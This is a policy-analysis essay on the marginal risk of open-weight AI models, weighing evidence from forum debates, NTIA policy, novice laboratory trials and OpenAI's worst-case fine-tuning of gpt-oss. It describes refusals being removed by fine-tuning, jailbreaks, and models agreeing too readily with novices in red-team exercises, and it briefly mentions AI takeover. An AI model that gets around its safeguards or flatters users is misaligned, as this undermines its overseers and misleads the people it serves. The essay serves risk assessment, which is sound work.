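In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn set two conditions that any case against open models must meet. The *substitution principle* requires evidence that models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere. For example, stopping a model from explaining gunpowder is pointless when an encyclopedia already explains it. The *blocker principle* requires evidence that a lack of information is a significant obstacle to building a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

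1a3orn argued that if lack of knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model could remove only that 0.1%. This is right if difficulty adds up like hours of work. But an attacker may have to overcome several separate obstacles, in which case the chances of overcoming each one multiply. Suppose one person in ten can acquire the knowledge, and one in a thousand of those can do the laboratory work. The laboratory work is the bigger obstacle, yet a model that gave everyone the knowledge would make success ten times as likely, raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Applying the blocker principle therefore requires evidence about how the obstacles combine as well as which is largest. Trials with novices provide some of this evidence.

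1a3orn applied the principles to a policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), by checking its citations on biological risk. None of the cited sources compared people who had a model with people who had only a search engine. In one cited experiment, students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic, but there was no control group. Anthropic had said that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker more than the internet alone could, but that the effect was probably small in 2023. It had not published the data behind this judgement.

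The criticism of the evidence is fair, though it partly misses the policy paper's claim. A commenter pointed to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues say they do not claim that existing models are too risky. They ask developers to assess each model and to be willing to withhold the weights if the risks outweigh the benefits. A lack of measured uplift in 2023 doesn't count strongly against that recommendation.

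1a3orn's comparison of language models with web search rests on the substitution principle. One of the researchers behind the hackathon replied that the comparison overlooks why people use language models. A model works like an inexpensive tutor that can explain experimental design, help interpret data and, unlike a textbook, answer follow-up questions from a confused reader.

1a3orn doubted that a tutor in weapons would be much more useful than a tutor in ordinary biotechnology, because the techniques are largely the same. 1a3orn added that someone who can't make a dangerous question look innocent to a closed model probably can't build a weapon either.

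This rejoinder implicitly changes the baseline. The claim behind the web-search comparison is that a model adds little to what people can look up. The claim behind the point about innocent questions is that a model might help a great deal as a tutor, but an open model adds little to the tutoring a closed one can give.

Another commenter, who favours open models, called the claim that AI is no use for bioweapons "ultimately a losing argument", since AI increasingly helps with most things. The commenter argued that paper and electric light also help with most things and nobody bans them, so what's needed is evidence that AI helps with weapons more than with other work. Someone else replied that the relevant comparison is whether a model helps attackers more than defenders. That seems the better test for release decisions, because a model that speeds up all of biology equally could still favour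 an attacker if defences take longer to build.

### A checklist for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make such arguments comparable. Their position paper has 25 authors, including employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all have an interest in open models. It adapts a method from computer security and asks anyone who claims that open models create a risk to complete six steps:

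1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the checklist to seven studies of different misuses and found six incomplete. They marked the hackathon paper as lacking four steps: the existing risk, evidence of marginal risk, the ease of defence, and the uncertainties. They argue that an incomplete study can't by itself show that open models have increased the risk to society, but they don't claim that such a study is wrong.

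Under the checklist, someone who compares an open release with a closed one has to examine the closed model's safeguards, which attackers can sometimes get around, rather than presume the closed model is safe.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats and reached opposite conclusions about them. The first was using AI to find security flaws in software automatically. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers had already been using automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They had also seen no evidence of criminals succeeding at it with open models.

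The second was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk considerable, even though people had long made such images with Photoshop and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. Users can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, and once somebody shares the tuned model, people with no skill can use it on a laptop or phone. There were already several documented cases of harm.

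This second case is a problem for a strict reading of the substitution principle, because open models added harm by making the task easier even though substitutes existed. 1a3orn's version allows for this, since it applies only if people can replace the model "with only a little inconvenience", and learning Photoshop is more than that. So pointing to a public source doesn't settle the question. One also has to find out how many people the inconvenience of using that source was stopping.

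The cybersecurity verdict depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 that casts some doubt on this. GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Researchers ran the experiment, and exploiting a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but Kapoor and colleagues could not find a result of this kind in 2024.

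Open models help defenders as well. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

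Kapoor and colleagues list several limits of the checklist. It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or the downsides of withholding the model. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A developer could therefore complete all six steps and still not know whether to release the model.

### The US government's position

In July 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, published a report on open weights that organised its analysis around marginal risks and benefits (NTIA, 2024). The agency considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or continuing to evaluate them while building the capacity to respond. It chose the last and concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time".

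NTIA admitted that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024), and it did not conclude that the marginal risk was low. It also conceded that its report gives "relatively little insight" into future releases, and it kept later restrictions open as an option. With so little evidence, the recommendation depended mostly on which side had to prove its case, and NTIA put that burden on those who wanted restrictions. Someone more concerned that published weights cannot be recalled might have put it on the developers.

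Policy has since changed more for closed models than for open ones. The Trump administration removed Biden-era rules on safety reviews, then introduced nominally voluntary reviews of new models in June 2026, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. In August, officials told the leading American companies that these tests would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Open models might face testing later if their abilities jump.

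The exemption makes some sense if open models are always less capable than the closed ones the government tests. But a test that begins after a jump in ability is of limited use for a model people have already downloaded.

The exemption may not last. In July the White House reportedly favoured banning particular Chinese open models on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 4 October President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, has warned that open models can serve "nefarious" purposes once released, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

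### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

One of the few attempts to put a number on the marginal risk is a forum essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The essay considers what would happen if companies published the weights of models that really could help amateurs make bioweapons.

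The author's answer is about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. Most years would have no additional deaths, and nearly all the expected harm comes from a small chance of a pandemic:

expected deaths a year = added chance of a pandemic each year × deaths in the pandemic

The author uses a figure of 30 million deaths for Covid-19. Dividing 100,000 by 30 million gives an added chance of about 0.33% a year, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. The essay's estimate of the increase is "somewhat more than 0.1%", but 0.1% would give only 30,000 deaths a year. The two figures are consistent if "somewhat more" means about three times as much, or if some of the pandemics would be much worse than Covid-19. The author stresses that pandemic deaths have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the average.

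The essay doesn't derive the probability, which depends on how many people attempt an attack, how much the model improves each person's chance of success, and how often a successful attempt starts a pandemic. For example, 0.33% could come from five serious attempts a year, an increase of one percentage point in each attempt's chance of success, and a one-in-fifteen chance that a success starts a pandemic. These numbers are invented, and other combinations would give the same probability.

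The number of attempts is especially uncertain. One commenter observed that terrorists could already do far more damage by simpler means but mostly don't try. The author agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but thought probabilities this low required only a few slightly competent attempts. Attempts could also become more common if an early attack got a lot of attention and others copied it, as happens with mass shootings in the United States. Another commenter thought 0.1% seemed too low.

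The table shows how the estimate changes when only one assumption changes. The essay suggests the range for filtering, and the other changes are illustrations.

| Change in assumption | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None (0.33% a year, 30 million deaths) | 100,000 |
| Added chance of 0.1% a year | 30,000 |
| Added chance of 1% a year | 300,000 |
| One pandemic in ten kills 300 million | 190,000 |
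| Filtering virology out of the training data cuts the risk by half to two-thirds | 33,000–50,000 |
| Closed models with weak safeguards already create half the risk | 50,000 |
| An equally capable open model is already available | close to 0 |

The last two rows change the baseline. The essay compares a world with such open models to one in which nobody publishes them *and* closed models have good safeguards against biological misuse. This is close to the second row of the earlier table, where marginal risk is high. The author knew the comparison was somewhat idealised and wrote in a footnote that OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were in use without such safeguards, with perhaps a 35% chance that o3 could already help substantially if someone used it skilfully.

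The estimate is hard to check against events. If the added chance of a pandemic is 0.33% a year, ten years would pass without an extra pandemic about 97% of the time, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence for or against the estimate.

### Why the author would still accept open models

If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. To match that, the ordinary benefits of open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a closed service. The author doubts that they are that large, in which case publishing would do more harm than good on these grounds alone.

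But the author is more worried about later AI systems that could take control from humans, and puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights might reduce that risk because researchers outside the companies can study a model's internal workings, retrain it freely and use versions that don't refuse requests. Open models also let the public see what AI can do. The author thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.

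A rough calculation shows why. The author expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people, which is 1.6 billion expected deaths in a world of eight billion. Preventing 100,000 of them would take a reduction of about one part in 16,000. If a year of open releases achieved more than that, it would prevent more deaths than it caused. A reduction that small seems easy to achieve, but nobody can measure it, and by the same arithmetic open models would do net harm if they made a takeover slightly more likely. The author mentions one way they might, by helping outside researchers make AI more capable.

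Commenters raised other doubts about publishing weights. One had looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and found very little, because researchers mostly used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. That would let companies publish small models and withhold the largest without losing much research. The author replied that people did use 70-billion-parameter models and would probably move to larger ones. Another commenter worried that a country such as North Korea, which probably can't build a leading model, could retrain a published one.

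Despite the estimated benefits, the author calls such a release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and would not campaign for it. The author also thinks that people who worry mainly about takeover should not campaign against it, but should instead press companies to keep their safety commitments, test their models properly, filter virology out of the training data and support better screening of DNA orders. Open weights would probably become harmful on balance once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help design new bioweapons.

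### How far open models lag

Whether an open release adds anything to what closed models offer depends partly on how far behind them it is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures this lag using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the older leader.

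The average gap in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch warns that both estimates may be too small, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and companies sometimes keep their best closed models unreleased.

The lag seems slightly longer for cyberattacks. In October 2026, Epoch estimated it at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

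A lag of a few months doesn't make the marginal risk small, because the risk depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. If they are weak, attackers have already had similar help for months and the open release adds little. If they work, the release gives that help to people the closed companies had been refusing, and the lag only determines when they get it. The lag also gives defenders warning, since they can expect an open model with a similar ability roughly half a year after a closed model first shows a dangerous one. That may be enough time to fix known flaws in software, but probably not to set up reliable screening of DNA orders worldwide.

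Judging by Epoch's index, the forum essay's scenario may no longer be hypothetical. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, compared with 143.4 for Opus 4. This is weak evidence about bioweapons because the index measures general ability, and Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the danger.

### Many small steps

Comparing each new model with the open models already available has a well-known weakness, which is that every release can look harmless beside the last one while the total risk keeps growing. If R₀ is the risk before any release and R₁, R₂ and so on are the risks after each one, the marginal risks add up to the whole increase:

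(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Suppose that over 20 releases, each slightly better than the last, models go from giving no useful help to giving the level of help in the forum essay. If each release adds the same number of expected deaths, 5,000 a year, a rule that allows any release adding fewer than 6,000 would allow all 20, which together add 100,000 a year.

Epoch's scores show steps of this kind. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146.5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 later that month. Each step is 1.7 points, well within the uncertainty of the scores, so a tester comparing each model with the one before could honestly report no clear difference every time. But Kimi K2.6 is 38.5 points above Llama 2 70B, from the model family used in the hackathon, which scored 113.1.

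The objection doesn't imply that risk rises with the number of open models. An attacker needs only the best one available, so ten equally good models are barely more dangerous than one. A higher score doesn't always mean more danger either, since defences may improve in the meantime.

It also doesn't show that a single developer is wrong to compare its model with existing ones. If a rival's equally capable model is already public, withholding another protects nobody. But the comparison is wrong for a government deciding what *all* developers may publish, because its choice affects the whole series. Its baseline should be the world without the series, which is roughly what the forum essay used. An awkward case falls between these two, when each developer expects the others to publish soon and treats the resulting risk as unavoidable.

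The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a think-tank proposal from October 2026, shows how the two comparisons can conflict. Under the proposal, American laboratories would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. The models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives but safe enough to publish, and according to the proposal, few models may meet both conditions. A model that beats every available alternative adds ability by definition, so its developers can't argue that people already have something just as good and would have to show that the added ability isn't dangerous.

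The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts comparison with existing tools as a useful test but argues that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards further and better reasoning makes misuse more practical. It therefore proposes defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. The results can warn defenders and give the next developer a more accurate baseline, even though the weights can't be recalled.

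## Laboratory trials: whether knowledge is what stops novices

Under the blocker principle from *Propaganda or Science*, a model adds little danger if lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle. Applying it requires knowing what goes wrong when untrained people try. For years the evidence came from history and planning exercises, but in the summer of 2025 researchers put 153 novices in a laboratory, gave half of them language models, and counted how many succeeded.

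### Five obstacles

An untrained person needs at least five things to make a biological weapon. They need *written knowledge*, the facts and procedures in papers and textbooks, and *troubleshooting*, the ability to work out why a step failed and what to change. They need the *hands-on skill* to carry out a procedure they already understand. They also need *materials*, including equipment, and the *intent* to go through with it. A chatbot can clearly supply written knowledge, and it can't supply materials. People disagree mostly about how much it helps with troubleshooting and hands-on skill.

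The hackathon researcher who compared a language model to a tutor thought it would also help with troubleshooting. When this researcher was new to a synthetic biology laboratory, they mostly asked how to check whether a step had worked and rarely asked how to hold a pipette.

Sceptics reply that much laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people can't fully write down and usually learn from each other in person. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) gives an example from physics. In the late twentieth century, a group in Moscow reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that laboratories in Britain and the United States could not reproduce, and the disagreement lasted two decades. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that such skill in biology includes muscle memory and sense memory, which people pick up from mentors.

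Historians of weapons programmes give a lot of weight to practical skill. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who carried out an oral history of American and Soviet work, argues that access to technology can't be what makes these weapons hard to produce, because anyone can buy most of it. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) likewise think pathogens are harder to handle skilfully than to obtain. Living organisms change and react to their surroundings, so people learn to work with them through long trial and error. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, even a good protocol needs adapting to the local water, equipment and reagents.

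But the boundary between tacit and written knowledge can move. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already eroded some tacit knowledge. SecureBio designed a test of practical troubleshooting to probe hands-on knowledge, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better on it than 94% of expert virologists. Jasper Götting, one of the test's designers, suggests in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call such knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to keep so many scattered facts in mind, which a model can do without that experience.

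Intent may be the largest obstacle. According to Transformer, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. This shows that few skilled people want to carry out an attack. It is less reassuring about people who want to but lack the skill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about that group because a model could give them the skill.

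### RAND's planning study

The first well-known study with a control group tested planning only. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams role-play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams used the internet alone, and others also had a language model. Experts scored the viability of the plans on a nine-point scale. According to the certification company AI CERTs, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). RAND, the think tank that ran the study, concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

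The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 or earlier. It is also weak evidence about models without refusals, since participants complained that the chatbots refused requests, as well as giving vague or wrong answers. A team experienced in getting around refusals wrote the highest-scoring plan, but one team is too small a sample to support a conclusion.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

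*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked every chatbot they knew of.

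Each person worked alone and had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. The first was accurate pipetting. The next three made up the core sequence: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The last was measuring RNA. Together the tasks resemble *reverse genetics*, in which a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence.

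Participants got safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols. They had to work out which items they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from, and the team had registered its main measure of success in advance.

The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that companies use to screen questions and answers. The models still had their trained refusals, but participants were asking about routine procedures, so refusals were probably not much of an obstacle. The trial is therefore a fairly good guide to what a novice could do with an equally capable open model. Such models now exist, at least by Epoch's general index, on which open models have overtaken Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial.

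Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

The models may have helped in smaller ways. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed every step except the final one in assembling DNA.

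Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. So the control group already had a good way to watch skilled people work, and the trial measured what models add to that. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Heavier model users did no better in cell culture than lighter users.

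### What so low a completion rate can reveal

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a companion survey in which 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts also overestimated how well the novices would do.

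| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast in the survey | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the completion rates assumed in planning, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the observed rate, a trial of that size can reliably detect only very large effects. If models doubled a novice's odds of success, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, or from five people to nine or ten. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

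The ratio between the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. The result is still strong evidence against the forecast. If 27% of people with models could complete the sequence, we would expect about 21 of the 77 to have done so.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. From it, they estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered comparison.

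The ratio of 1.42 applies to one task. Three independent gains of that size would compound to almost 2.9 over the core sequence, but the same analysis estimated the ratio for that sequence at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that there was probably no large effect and that there were signs of a modest one.

A modest effect matters more when more people make an attempt. Multiplying 6.6% by 1.32 gives 8.7%, or about two more successes in every hundred attempts. The trial left out buying materials and setting up equipment, so these would be successes in a laboratory that somebody else had stocked. The tasks were also separate exercises, and simpler in places than the real work, so nobody in either group built a virus from start to finish. On the other hand, real attackers could take longer than eight weeks and learn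 to use the models better. For example, four in ten of the people with models never gave them a photograph of their work.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

The trial's results for individual tasks don't fit very well with the conclusion many readers drew from it, that hands-on skill is what stops novices. The organisers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and it was the task where models helped most. Models did worst at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is in reading sequences on a screen.

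Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, and then a method for joining them. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 people then produced the right product, so the laboratory work looked like the obstacle.

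But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. The notebooks show that only 33 people used a correct combination in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The other 31 could not have succeeded, however good their lab technique was.

| People with models | Number |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
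| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 participants who chose correctly, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues treat the 41% as an upper estimate of how often novices can do the laboratory part. Those who chose correctly were probably more able than the others, who might have done worse even with good advice. If the others had done equally well, about 25 of the 60 participants would have succeeded instead of 12.

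This changes how the blocker principle applies. For about half of the people who attempted this task, the first obstacle was knowledge, which the models failed to supply because they often gave wrong answers. Better models could remove that obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, but they did not run one. The people who got past the knowledge obstacle still had a 59% failure rate at the next, so hands-on skill matters too.

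### Large gains on written and computer-based tasks

Models help novices a great deal when they only have to answer questions, without doing bench work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had leading models from 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, both also used in the laboratory trial.

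Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the troubleshooting test that o3 had done so well on, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists without models scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, because the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

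The study was only partly randomized. The 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds were randomly assigned to one condition, but the other ten alternated between having models and not having them. The models kept their ordinary safeguards, but these seem to have been of little use, since nine in ten of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

One of the eight benchmarks, a long virology exercise, showed no benefit from using models. People without them scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so perhaps much of the benefit on the other tasks came from finding the right information. Other explanations are possible, since the models weren't given the paper, some refused, and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

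The gap between this study and the laboratory trial is too big to be entirely due to chance. On the same scale as the laboratory estimate, the odds ratio is a gain of roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times for written and computer-based tasks, compared with 0.74 to 2.62 times for a typical bench task.

Experts write test questions in the correct technical terms and include the details that matter, but a novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to notice and describe those details before a model can help. The novice may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer. A wrong answer on a test affects only one question, but in a laboratory it can waste several days of work, and one uncorrected mistake is enough to spoil everything that follows. A written test also leaves out the physical work.

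Even models working without a novice have trouble with part of this. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The benchmark has just 20 tasks and counts what the laboratory did as the right answer, so a different but sensible choice would lose points. Still, the results suggest that a model can know a lot of biology and still have trouble choosing the next experiment.

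Robots might eventually replace manual laboratory skill. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments, which an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks carried out, and that the cost of making a test protein fell 40% below the previous record. People chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the materials. An attacker would also have to get past the company that owns the robots, which can ask customers what they are making.

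### Skilled people, and the models of 2026

The trial tested novices. For people who already have training, a laboratory and money, knowledge may well be the main thing missing, in which case the blocker principle is a reason to worry about models. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's judgement of its own product, and it doesn't contradict the trial's findings because it concerns a different group.

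Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a planning exercise with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those who had the model scored 0.64 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though no plan was fully workable. Like RAND's study, the exercise tested plans on paper, but it used a much stronger model and participants who could tell good advice from bad. According to Transformer's summary of red-team exercises on Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, models generally made experts faster but confused novices by agreeing with them too readily, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

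Developers have become less willing to rule out that their models could give novices dangerous help. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift.

That uncertainty remains, because as of early November 2026 nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of novices doing laboratory work with a 2026 model. The only other laboratory study with a control group is older and much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Most newer tests have no human participants. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday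 wet-lab science*, published on 6 November, describes a benchmark of how well AI agents interpret raw laboratory data.

Time is a bigger obstacle to these trials than money. One of the Active Site trial's leaders, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one leading biology benchmark. But the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post therefore proposes running such a trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This works for a closed model, because its developer can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a danger. The post acknowledges that this approach doesn't work for releases that nobody can roll back, which include all open weights. Their developers would need the trial's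 results before release, and companies typically leave only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it.

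## OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, before publishing their weights in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it accepted that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals or to cause harm directly, and that it could not then add protections or withdraw access. It therefore based its release decision on what others could turn the models into by fine-tuning them.

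*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's team trained gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models, to be as dangerous as they could make it, as an attacker might. The paper points out that other developers of open-weight models had instead reported how often the released model refuses unsafe requests, which does not show what a modified version will do.

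The released model's safety training did well by the usual measures, and in OpenAI's tests the model resisted 98 to 99% of known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get past refusals. But after OpenAI trained it further with rewards for compliance, it refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. Outsiders soon did something similar, and CFG, a European think tank, counts hundreds of gpt-oss versions with the refusals removed.

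OpenAI published only post-trained models and no base weights, although a researcher soon produced a version that behaves much like a base model.

### The threshold and the simulated attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. The released gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three categories.

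OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. It also asked about marginal risk, meaning whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The team left self-improvement out of the adversarial training because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and they thought extra training would add little.

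The simulated attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million to rent at the $2 an hour used for Olmo 3. The attacker could therefore spend roughly that much on modifying the model. Even $1 million is 5,000 times the reported cost of tuning Spicyboros. Wallace and colleagues also used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, which few attackers could match.

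### A willing model and a practised one

OpenAI trained a helpful-only version of gpt-oss to comply with requests that the released model refuses. It gave other versions additional training on either biology or cybersecurity tasks.

Helpful-only training makes a model more willing to help, but not necessarily more skilled. If asked to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, a helpful-only model will try, but may do no better than the original model. A model trained on many protocols containing mistakes may succeed where the helpful-only model fails. A developer that tests only the helpful-only version therefore learns what the model can do now when it doesn't refuse, but could miss what an attacker could train it to do.

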